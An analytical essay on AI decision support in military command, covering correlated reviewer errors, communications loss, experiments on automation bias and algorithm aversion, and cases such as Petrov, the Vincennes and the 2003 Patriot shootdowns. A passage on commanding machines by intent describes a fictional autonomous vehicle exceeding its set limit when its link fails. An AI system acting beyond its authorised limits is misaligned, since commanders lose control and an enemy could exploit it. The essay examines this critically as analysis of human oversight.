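Suppose a wrong recommendation goes through a company, a brigade and a corps, and the reviewer at each level misses 40% of errors. If the reviewers err independently, the chance that all of them miss a given error is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If they all miss the same errors, 40% get through, because the second and third reviewers catch no more than the first.

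Reviewers who rely on the same model or data are likely to miss the same errors. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) includes a scenario in which one system keeps the strategic, operational and tactical levels of command consistent. Annett and Giordano, in *artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, report plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified and unclassified American defence networks. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, warns that AI agents can fail together because many of them run on the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

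None of these works measures how far reviewers' errors overlap, so this is an argument about what could happen. Real staffs probably fall between full overlap and full independence, because people at different levels know different things even when they use the same software. If the three reviewers catch or miss half of the errors together and judge the other half independently, about 23% get through (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 6.4%), which is still more than three times the 6.4% under full independence.

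A company commander who calls brigade may not get an independent second opinion if the AI systems at both levels share data and a model. For example, the commander may report that a bridge has collapsed while brigade's system shows it intact, because both systems use the same map. A duty officer who checks with an AI assistant built on the same model will learn little more.

However, independent reviewers also stop more good strikes. Suppose each one rejects 10% of good strikes and any of them can stop a strike. Three independent reviewers would let about 73% of the good strikes go ahead, compared with 90% if all three made the same mistakes. Out of 1,000 recommended strikes, 50 of them wrong, three independent reviewers would stop about 17 more wrongful strikes than a single reviewer would, but also about 162 more good ones. If every rejection is final, that is worthwhile only if a wrongful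 strike is nearly ten times as bad as a missed one. A shared model also has the advantage, Nichols points out, that engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every copy.

### When communications fail

Neads and colleagues describe two ways to supply a unit with computing power. With reach-back, most of the staff and computers stay in a protected rear area and a small forward headquarters connects to them. On the Australian Exercise Hamel, this reduced the forward brigade headquarters from about 250 people to 75. With edge systems, the unit carries its own computers. It transmits less and can work alone, but it has more equipment to carry and power.

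A unit that depends on reach-back for AI advice loses that advice when the link goes down. Nichols adds that a policy or contract dispute can remove a model before any enemy acts, citing the 2026 order for American federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

A unit that loses contact with headquarters can still get advice from an edge system, but its picture of the battle starts to differ from the one at headquarters. The company's system records what the company sees, while the brigade's records what everyone else reports. After two hours, the company's system may show a minefield unknown to the brigade, and the brigade's may show enemy tanks that have moved since the company lost contact. Each system can recommend a route that is sensible given its data, and the two routes can conflict. The company commander then has good reason to rely on the local system for the ground nearby,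 but much less for enemy forces farther away.

Such differences are hard for the people using the system to spot. On a British exercise that Neads and colleagues describe, the screen kept showing some units' old positions because bandwidth was limited. The staff stopped trusting the system, checked every position by radio and eventually went back to paper maps. They could do this because their voice radios still worked. A company that has also lost voice radio cannot ask headquarters what has changed.

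### Skills that fade

An officer needs to read the ground, estimate times and think of options that nobody has listed to depart sensibly from a plan. Officers who accept a recommended route every day get less practice at these skills, which they need most when the system fails or is wrong. The pilots of Air France flight 447 were in a similar position when the autopilot disconnected and they had to fly by hand with little practice.

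The military evidence that relying on AI weakens officers' skills is thin. Neads and colleagues report a concern that digital systems are already causing basic military skills to fade, and Wilcox and Metcalf assert that people who grow comfortable with AI will think less critically. Neither work measures a decline over time. In a July 2025 war game that Wilcox and Metcalf observed at the U.S. Army War College, a team asked an assistant built on GPT-4o for a plan. The plan did not account for limits on resources. When the players realised this after half an hour, one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game as a result. The episode shows excessive deference more clearly than lost skill, since the players did find the flaw, though officers who had planned with such an assistant throughout their careers might have missed it.

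AI can also give officers more practice. Jensen and Kwon want the Army to train commanders and staffs continually in simulated battles, as Ukraine does for air defence. A lieutenant who plans fifty routes in a simulator, and looks at the AI's answer only after choosing, could develop better judgement than one who gets a few field exercises a year.

### A route that meets the order and defeats its purpose

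Suppose a company has to secure a river ford before the rest of its brigade crosses. Its written order is to hold the near bank by 06:00. The brigade commander's intent is to get the brigade across before the enemy learns where it is crossing. Twenty minutes before the company reaches a fork in the road, the AI system recommends taking the valley road, which would get it to the ford at 05:30, rather than a forest track, which would get it there at 06:40. The system ranks routes by arrival time and known threats, because the staff entered the deadline but not the need for secrecy.

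The company's scouts then report a van with an antenna beside the valley road that may belong to an enemy drone team. If the team sees the column, the enemy can work out where the brigade will cross and move its reserve to the far bank. The company would reach the ford on time, but the crossing would probably fail.

The company commander thinks there is a 60% chance that the van is hostile. By the valley road, the crossing has perhaps a 20% chance of success if the van is hostile and 90% if it isn't. The forest track gives about 70% either way, because engineers will reach the ford soon after 06:00 and have nobody protecting them. The road therefore has an overall chance of 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 90%, or 48%, against 70% for the track. The track is better if the chance that the van is hostile is above about 29%.

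If communications are working, the commander should call brigade before reaching the fork. Brigade may know that the van belongs to a friendly unit, in which case the company should take the road. Brigade might also be able to hold the engineers back for forty minutes, which would remove the track's main disadvantage.

If the duty officer replies only that the system recommends the road, the company commander has learned nothing new, since the system made that recommendation before the scouts reported. The company commander should then ask for the brigade commander's decision. If the brigade commander hears about the van and still orders the company to take the road, the company has an order rather than a recommendation and should follow it, since the brigade commander may have reasons for accepting the risk that the company doesn't know about.

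Without communications, the commander keeps trying to reach brigade until the company reaches the fork, then has to decide alone. The track serves the brigade commander's intent by keeping the crossing hidden, but it puts coordination at risk because the engineers would be unprotected and brigade artillery might fire into the forest, thinking it is empty. The commander therefore checks the fire plan in the written order. If the plan includes the forest before dawn, the track is too dangerous, and the company has to choose between taking the road and waiting under cover for contact with brigade.

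If the forest is clear of planned fire, the company takes the track. The commander sends two light vehicles ahead, an option the system never offered, to meet the engineers by 06:00 and tell them to wait in the trees. The commander also keeps trying to send brigade the new route and arrival time.

A copy of the AI system on the company's vehicles could be very useful here. Once the commander enters the van as a threat, the system can recalculate the routes and check whether the track will bear heavy vehicles. But its information about the enemy stops at the moment the link failed. Brigade's system may still show the company on the valley road, so when the link returns, brigade may first demand to know why the company is late.

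The record will then include a rejected recommendation and an arrival forty minutes after the deadline, but it cannot include what the drone team would have seen on the valley road. A company commander who expects brigade to judge the decision by that record will be tempted to take the road.

### Commanding machines by intent

Some writers want to extend mission command to the machines themselves. Hepworth and colleagues propose that commanders direct machines by intent and limits, which they call "meaningful human command". They contrast this with "meaningful human control", in which a person supervises a system and can intervene in what it does. Close supervision slows the machine considerably and needs a dependable link, which an enemy can jam. Under the proposal, the commander would stay accountable through testing and certification before the mission, limits set in the order, and the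 ordinary rules of military responsibility.

In one fictional example, a driverless vehicle evacuates a wounded soldier when aircraft cannot reach the unit. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses one with some tree cover, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. Dust on the trail slows the vehicle and adds 2–3%, which is within the limit. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message fails to get through, so it takes the detour without approval, and the commander approves it when contact returns.

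A human driver who went beyond the limit in this way would have shown disciplined initiative, but the vehicle did so because it had lost contact. That does little harm when the limit is a few minutes of travel time. If a weapon loosened its limits whenever its link failed, however, an enemy could change its behaviour by jamming it. The commander would have to specify which limits are preferences and which always apply.

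Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge other problems. A commander can have confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. Researchers measure shared understanding by questioning the humans, while the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". The commander in the story talks to the vehicle, but a real system would need the intent, constraints and actions in a form it can process. Hepworth and colleagues still conclude that a machine can work with intent, mission orders and bounded initiative, a question that a 2020 assessment answered "yes and no". They base this partly on their own story, in which the vehicle interprets its orders correctly, but the story is weak evidence that a real vehicle would.

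Nichols, a U.S. Air Force cyber officer who runs dozens of AI agents as a hobby, reports that agents can receive intent, though he failed to convey it until he learned how. He proposes year-long military trials in which ten people command a unit of agents, starting with intelligence and cyber operations and excluding lethal force. He stresses that responsibility does not pass down to the agents, because an agent has no career to lose and no guilty mind in law. The commander therefore has to answer even for tasks that one agent gave another and no human wrote.

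In the evacuation story, the vehicle repeats its mission and main constraints to the commander before setting off, as a human subordinate does in a military back brief. Software that only advises could do the same. If the system in the ford example had done this at midnight, it would have given the deadline but left out the need for secrecy, and the staff could have corrected it before the company moved. They would also have needed to test it on a few routes, because a system can repeat the commander's purpose accurately and still rank roads by arrival time.

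## Experiments on whether soldiers defer too much or too little

Most writers on military AI expect automation bias to be the bigger problem. They reason that AI errors tend to look plausible, so a busy staff will approve them. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal and ethical scholars often repeat this claim without evidence, and that they overlook research on algorithm aversion, which found that people facing high-risk decisions were often reluctant to rely on machines.

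An armed force needs to know whether its staff defer to the software too much or too little. If they follow too many bad recommendations, it should make overriding easier, but if they already reject too many good ones, easier overrides will let more launchers escape. Staff who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones will make both errors, however much they trust the software in general.

### Following wrong advice

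*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most direct test of automation bias on future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first practiced on five pictures, with feedback and no time limit. They then judged ten test pictures with some of the features hidden and a limit of ten or seven seconds.

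After answering, the cadet usually received advice and could keep or change the answer. In about one trial in nine, the cadet received no advice. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the experimenters described as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university. These people came from a 2022 experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the same task. In that experiment, people who knew only a little about AI over-relied on it more than people who knew a lot.

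The analysis covered only the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice by looking carefully. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials counted (20 of 516), compared with 9.0% for the public (143 of 1,592). Both figures are low partly because the advice was correct in about half of those trials. Kahn and colleagues then analysed only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in it. In that analysis, the probability of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0–21.3%).

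It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets may also have been better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answer when a tested system disagrees. The cadets still did better after adjustment for practice scores, but those scores were based on only five pictures, so they are a rough measure of skill. Neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the view that education about AI protected the cadets.

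The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, 72% were men compared with 43% of the public sample, and all attended one American academy. Participation was voluntary, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points.

Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated, partly because they paid attention to how well tested the source was. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response was sensible given what the experimenters had told them. But chance decided whether the advice was right, so every source was right only about half the time, however well tested it was said to be. Anyone who could identify aircraft better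 than chance would have done best to ignore the advice. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a cadet who judges advice well from one who is merely stubborn.

### Rejecting correct advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The figures do not support this conclusion, because they appear to include trials in which the participant and the AI agreed.

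The problem comes from counting people as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who correctly answers "enemy" and then hears the AI agree has no reason to change, and so is counted as rejecting correct advice. According to the description of the method, the analysis looked for advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that. Each cadet saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice on these pictures. The published total is 516, but the advice would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those trials, because half the advice was wrong and there were only two possible answers.

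About 258 of the 516 trials would have had correct advice. Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these as rejections, and in the other 29 or so, cadets changed a wrong first answer to the correct one. Most of the recorded rejections must have been trials where the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. If all 229 had been real disagreements, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in all 258 trials, yet the same cadets had just got 77% of the practice pictures right.

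The true rate of rejection depends on how often the first answers were right. If cadets did as well as they had during practice, their first answer would have been wrong in about 59 of the 258 trials with correct advice. They changed it in 29, so they would have rejected correct advice in about half of the real disagreements. The same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 80% for the public, which would mean that cadets were more willing to accept correct advice as well as better at resisting wrong advice. But time pressure probably made the first answers worse than during practice, and reclassifying a dozen trials changes the cadets' rate considerably, so the experiment does not establish the rate of algorithm aversion.

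A similar problem arises when the advice is wrong. A cadet who mistakes an enemy aircraft for a friendly one, and then hears the AI make the same mistake, will probably keep the wrong answer. This counts as a correct rejection because the cadet did not switch. If cadets were wrong about 23% of the pictures before any advice arrived, and switched to follow wrong advice on another 8%, then they gave the wrong final answer on about 31% of the pictures the AI got wrong. A headquarters estimating how many bad recommendations its reviewers will let through should start from a figure like 31% rather than 8%.

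An Australian experiment gives better evidence that people fail to use correct advice. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance party with a remote-controlled weapon from 500 metres away. In video clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger approached or walked past the party and then produced a weapon or a harmless object. Trainees could shoot by moving a crosshair and clicking the mouse, but the rules allowed them to do so only after they had positively identified hostile intent.

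In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed people video clips, some without labels and others with labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that marks objects on a video feed. They made half of these labels wrong. They stress that they recorded what people did instead of asking for their opinions. They also point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will take notice of it.

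The trainees in this experiment apparently did not take much notice. In the first round, 54 of them made correct decisions in 78.6% of clips with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong labels. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for a second group of 27. The corresponding figures were 69.4%, 66.7% and 72.2%, which means that the second group did best with wrong labels. None of the differences was statistically significant. (The Australian report assigns these percentages to one of its two sets of clips, but they average to its totals for both sets.)

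The second group made only 324 decisions, 108 for each kind of labelling. When about 70% of decisions are correct, two sets of 108 have to differ by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be significant. Labels could therefore have changed one decision in ten without producing a significant result, and a change of that size would matter a great deal in a force striking 300 targets a day.

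The trainees' mistakes also came mostly from one object, an oddly shaped camera. According to the researchers' statistical model for clear footage, a gunner facing someone in military clothing would decide correctly 94% of the time if the person held a rifle but only 32% of the time if the person held the camera, mistakenly shooting the other 68% of the time.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trainees hesitated to fire. They report that trainees decided correctly 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot. These rates conflict with the model. The figures would fit if they instead meant that 96% of decisions to hold fire and 69% of shots were correct. On that reading, trainees shot more than four in ten of the people they should have spared, even in clear footage. Correct labels could have prevented many of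 those shots, but trainees did hardly any better overall with them. The model estimates only an average effect for each set of clips, so it could have missed a benefit limited to the camera.

Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Their distrust was justified because half the labels were wrong, though it resembles algorithm aversion. The experimenters had also warned everyone that the labels could be wrong. For future experiments, they recommend a system that is right about 80% of the time, which would let participants benefit from its advice.

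Participants' reports of how the labels affected them did not match their choices. In the blurred round, they reported that correct labels had helped them in 37.7% of cases and that wrong labels had harmed their decisions in 45.2%, but their choices showed neither effect. They also remained confident in most of their wrong decisions. Surveys that ask soldiers whether they would trust an AI system may therefore poorly predict how they would use it.

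### Trusting a machine less than a person

The largest military experiment found that people were warier of AI than of human analysts. *Black Box Warfare*, by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system that a military uses for targeting. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would judge intelligence from either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer the analysts because of concerns about the AI's limits and about who would be accountable.

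In an experiment described by Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers rather than AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the experimenters found no evidence of automation bias. Their abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" and adds that explanations led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

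The result is evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically accept whatever a machine recommends. It is weaker evidence that they reject its recommendations too often, because it compares trust in the AI with trust in human analysts, not with the AI's accuracy. If participants trusted the analysts too much, their lower trust in the AI may have been about right. They could also have trusted both too much, which would be automation bias even though they preferred the humans.

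The larger difference at high collateral damage does not prove aversion either. Suppose an officer believes that intelligence from human analysts is right 95% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time. By the decision rule for overrides, and without other evidence, the officer should approve a human-sourced strike unless a wrongful strike is more than 19 times as bad as a missed one. For an AI-sourced strike, the limit is 9 times. If a wrongful strike would be 5 times as bad, because few civilians are nearby, the officer should approve both. If it would be 12 times as bad, the officer should approve only the human-sourced strike. A modest difference in trust thus has no effect when the stakes are low and a large effect when they are high, even if the officer reasons perfectly. Whether the officer is averse to algorithms depends on whether the AI really is less accurate than the analysts.

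The approval rate also doesn't measure how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommended strikes are wrong, and that reviewers approve 90% of the recommendations when they come from analysts but 80% when they come from AI. If reviewers cannot tell which strikes are wrong, the 100 additional rejections will stop about 5 wrongful strikes and 95 good ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrongful strike is at least 19 times as bad as rejecting a good one. If 30 of the additional rejections were of wrongful strikes, that threshold would fall to 70/30, or about 2.3, even though the approval rate would be the same.

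If the explanations closed the gap by making people approve more of the AI's strikes, that was an improvement only if most of the additional strikes were good ones. An explanation that reveals the age of an image can help a reviewer find an error, but one that merely makes the system look thorough can increase approval of good and bad strikes alike. To distinguish these effects, an experiment has to include recommendations known to be wrong and measure how often people approve them with and without the explanation.

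West Point cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. They nonetheless doubted AI in general. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points, while in the public sample, those who agreed led by about 27 points. Yet cadets were also more likely than the public to find AI exciting and see many beneficial uses for it, so an armed force that treated enthusiasm about AI as a sign of over-reliance would have wrongly singled them out.

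Lushenko's October 2023 survey of American war-college officers helps explain what such general attitudes depend on. Earlier studies of Australian and Korean soldiers had mostly described attitudes without testing their causes, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. Lushenko asked each officer to rate AI systems in nine imaginary scenarios from a large war against a comparable enemy. The scenarios varied in nine respects, including the system's precision and autonomy and the numbers of civilians killed and soldiers saved.

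On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a human shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Trust fell the most, to 0.47, for systems that killed the most civilians. It made little difference whether the system operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or Russia also had one. One officer expressed clear algorithm aversion, writing, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but on average the officers trusted more precise systems more.

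Officers gave the same answer 87% of the time when Lushenko repeated a scenario, so they were not answering at random. But they may not have been rating trust, which Lushenko defines as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. A system can perform as its users expect and still kill many civilians, so the officers' strong reaction to civilian deaths may reflect disapproval of the results more than doubts about reliability. The officers were also responding to an imaginary war and did not have to accept or reject any recommendations.

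### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Kahn and colleagues compared people's answers with the correct answers, while Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky compared approval of AI intelligence with approval of human intelligence. Both findings could be true, because a soldier could prefer human analysts and still follow an AI system when it is wrong.

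| Study | Participants | Decision | Information about the advice | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile | How much testing the source had undergone | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Whether to approve a strike | Whether it came from AI or people, sometimes with more detail | People approved fewer AI-sourced strikes, but detail closed the gap |
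| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Whether to shoot a person in a video | A warning that labels could be wrong | Labels had no detectable effect |
| Lushenko | Officers at two American war colleges | How far to trust an imaginary system | Precision, autonomy, casualties and other features | Trust rose with precision and fell with civilian deaths |

The stakes probably explain part of the difference between the Israeli and West Point results. The Israeli participants had to consider civilian deaths, and their preference for human intelligence was strongest when the expected harm was high. West Point cadets who mislabelled an aircraft faced no consequences, even within the scenario. The cadets also knew how much testing each source had undergone. This may have had the same effect as the detailed information in the Israeli study, since people who know something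 about the quality of advice have less need to judge it by whether it came from a human or a machine. No experiment has varied both kinds of information together, so this is conjecture.

How much people defer also depends on how easily they can check the advice. The Australian gunners could see the stranger themselves, and Dobos and colleagues think they relied on what they saw because people trust direct perception more than information from an unfamiliar tool. A staff officer has no comparable way to check a recommended plan. None of the four studies asked participants to judge a specific course of action or an assessment of the enemy's intentions, where checking is hardest and automation bias could be much stronger.

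The West Point cadets also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. In a headquarters the recommendation often arrives first, so the officer may have no answer of their own to defend. The cadets might have followed the AI more often if they had seen its answer together with the picture.

Time pressure varied less than the time limits suggest. Cadets had seven or ten seconds for each picture, but the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. Some Australian participants found the 20-second clips slow and felt no urgency. Neither experiment tested people ten hours into a shift with a queue of targets waiting, or reproduced the very short reviews that journalists have reported from Gaza. Fatigue and workload could increase reliance on the software, and a short, quiet session is weak evidence that they do not.

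The most important difference from real use may be how often the advice was wrong. The AI was right only about half the time at West Point and in Australia, and the Australian trainees often noticed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People stop looking for mistakes when they never see any, so an officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row is less likely to notice if the 201st is wrong. These experiments therefore probably understate how much people would defer to a system that is usually right.

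The participants also differ. The West Point cadets were in their early twenties and had never commanded a unit, and only four of the 81 Australians reported combat experience. Most of Lushenko's officers were between 36 and 55. The Israeli participants belonged to a force that was already using AI in targeting. Experience could make people better at spotting errors or simply more confident in their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat their experiment with non-commissioned officers and more senior officers, which would help show whether the cadets' results depend on age, rank or training.

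The evidence supports Shereshevsky's objection to treating automation bias as inevitable, but it does not show that algorithm aversion is the more common error among soldiers, because the West Point count of rejections includes agreements, the Australian labels deserved little trust, and the Israeli comparison was with human intelligence.

### Advice that a superior has endorsed

No subordinate in these experiments had to override advice that a superior could see or had endorsed. The cadets and gunners had no brigade commander watching the same screen, and they did not have to explain at a later meeting why they had rejected the recommended route.

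When a superior is present, officers who fear blame may approve or reject too many recommendations, depending on which mistakes the force punishes. They might also examine a recommendation more carefully because someone will ask about it. None of the four studies can show which effect is strongest.

Subordinates can also have good reason to follow a recommendation that a superior has endorsed, because the superior may know something they do not. An experiment would have to separate this from fear. Suppose company commanders receive a recommended route and then a report from their scouts that an enemy drone team is watching it. Some see only the software's recommendation, some know that brigade can see whether they accept it, and some see that the brigade commander has already approved it. The experimenters could tell half of the last group that the brigade commander has read the scouts' report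 and the other half that the commander has not. If the second half take the route just as readily, respect for the commander's better information cannot explain their choice.

The participants would need more options than in the existing experiments, where people could only keep or change an answer, or shoot or hold fire. A company commander can also ask brigade a question, wait for another drone pass, or change the route slightly. If endorsement made people ask more questions and reject fewer recommendations, counting only rejections would make this good behaviour look like deference.

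Another useful experiment would test what people do when the system recommends nothing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure errors made in this situation, because participants could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice. In a company, a commander might see movement in the trees while the shared display shows a clear road. Acting on that movement may be harder when the commander's superior is looking at the same display.

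Kahn and colleagues suggest team-based laboratory experiments to test what happens when standing procedures tell personnel to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants. The same kind of experiment could test the effect of a superior endorsing the AI's recommendation. The main practical obstacle is the number of decisions required. Suppose officers reject 60% of wrong recommendations when acting alone and 45% when a superior has endorsed the recommendation. An experiment would need about 170 judgements of wrong recommendations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if each officer makes several judgements.

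If the system were wrong only 5% of the time, an experiment would need 3,400 recommendations in each condition to include 170 wrong ones. Making half the advice wrong, as experimenters did at West Point and in Australia, saves a lot of effort, but participants who notice will stop relying on the system. Large headquarters exercises can avoid this problem because staff there already work with the software for days. Organisers could plant a few errors among many sound recommendations, vary whether the commander appears to have approved them, and record both the errors that staff catch and the good recommendations they reject.

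## Five military cases, 1983 to 2026

Soldiers in real operations have superiors watching them, lives at stake and other work waiting, all of which the experiments lacked. But real cases have no control group, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from people with reputations to defend. The first three cases below involved older automation, rather than modern AI, that processed radar and satellite signals by rules engineers had written. They are still useful because the people in them had to decide within minutes whether to trust a machine's output.

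### A Soviet missile warning, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system showed one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. Soviet investigators later concluded that a satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

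The Soviet Union never published an investigation, so the account comes mainly from interviews that Petrov gave many years later, including one with David Hoffman of The Washington Post in 1999. Petrov doubted the warning mainly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had faults, and the ground radars showed no attack. That was weaker evidence than it sounds, because missiles from America would not have risen into the radars' view for several more minutes.

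The number of missiles was much stronger evidence of a false alarm. If one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show only a handful, then L, the ratio used in the decision rule for overrides, would be 0.5/0.01, or 50. Petrov was not counting the system's evidence twice, because the software had reported the launches without using any information about how the United States would begin a war.

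Petrov had no launch button and nobody ordered him to launch, although in popular versions of the story he refuses to press a button or disobeys an order. His job was to judge the warning and report it, and the decision to retaliate belonged to the political leadership and the General Staff. When Petrov received an award in New York in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither country would have used nuclear weapons based on data from a single system, though the mission had an interest in making Soviet controls look safe. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that nobody above him would have contradicted a report of an attack. He had the authority to call the warning false, but no public evidence shows what the leadership would have done if he had called it real.

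Petrov also had the skill, since he was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he had a few minutes to think. But he lacked protection. His superiors reprimanded him for leaving the duty log blank during the alarm and never rewarded him. Petrov thought a reward would have forced them to blame the people who had built the system.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that the ship's Aegis air-defence system "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output.

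The official investigation, which Rear Admiral William Fogarty completed that same month, supports a narrower claim. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was inside a commercial air corridor, climbing steadily, and transmitting a transponder code that civilian aircraft use. But Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Identification was the crew's job, and they suspected an enemy from the start because the aircraft had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The civilian code did not rule out a fighter, since military aircraft could transmit such codes too.

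A sailor then reported a different code, which the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The ship's recordings contain no such signal from the airliner. Fogarty's team thought the sailor might have picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment was still pointed at the range where the airliner had first appeared. After the sailor's report, crew members called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, but the recordings show it climbing through about 12,000 feet. The investigation attributed the mistake partly to "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data", and used the term "scenario fulfillment" for how people fitted new information to the attack they expected.

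The error was therefore one of human judgement, as the usual summary says, but this does not mean that the crew distrusted the machine. The investigation describes people misreading and misreporting data, not seeing the correct altitude and deciding that Aegis was wrong. The captain, Will Rogers, also relied on what others told him. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, and sailors had to compare successive numbers on a small readout to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the investigation and asked the Navy to look at improving the display.

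In a 2001 study of data quality, Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma describe another possible cause. Aegis had merged two records of the airliner under a new track number, then reused the old number for a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. If that happened, the way Aegis assigned track numbers contributed to the error, even though its data were correct.

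Rogers had full authority to hold fire. One officer raised the possibility of a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged the remark. But he had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between first learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and during that time the ship was also manoeuvring and shooting at boats. The correct information existed but did not reach him in a usable form. Few of the crew had combat experience.

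Fear of blame probably favoured firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship in the Gulf, the frigate Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark had not fired back, and the Navy relieved its captain of command. After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the Navy disciplined nobody. An officer comparing the two outcomes would have learned that wrongly holding fire was riskier for a career than wrongly firing, though this does not show what Rogers was thinking that morning.

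### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a battery hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both of its crew. On 2 April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot received a radar-lock warning and fired at the source, which turned out to be a Patriot radar, though nobody died.

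The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was about to hit them. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they lacked the wider air picture that other units had because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

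The inquiry also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since the aircraft's flight path was about to change. A short delay would have been the best override, without anyone having to identify the object. But waiting is hard for people who think a missile is coming at them, and the crew had learned in training to engage early and trust the system.

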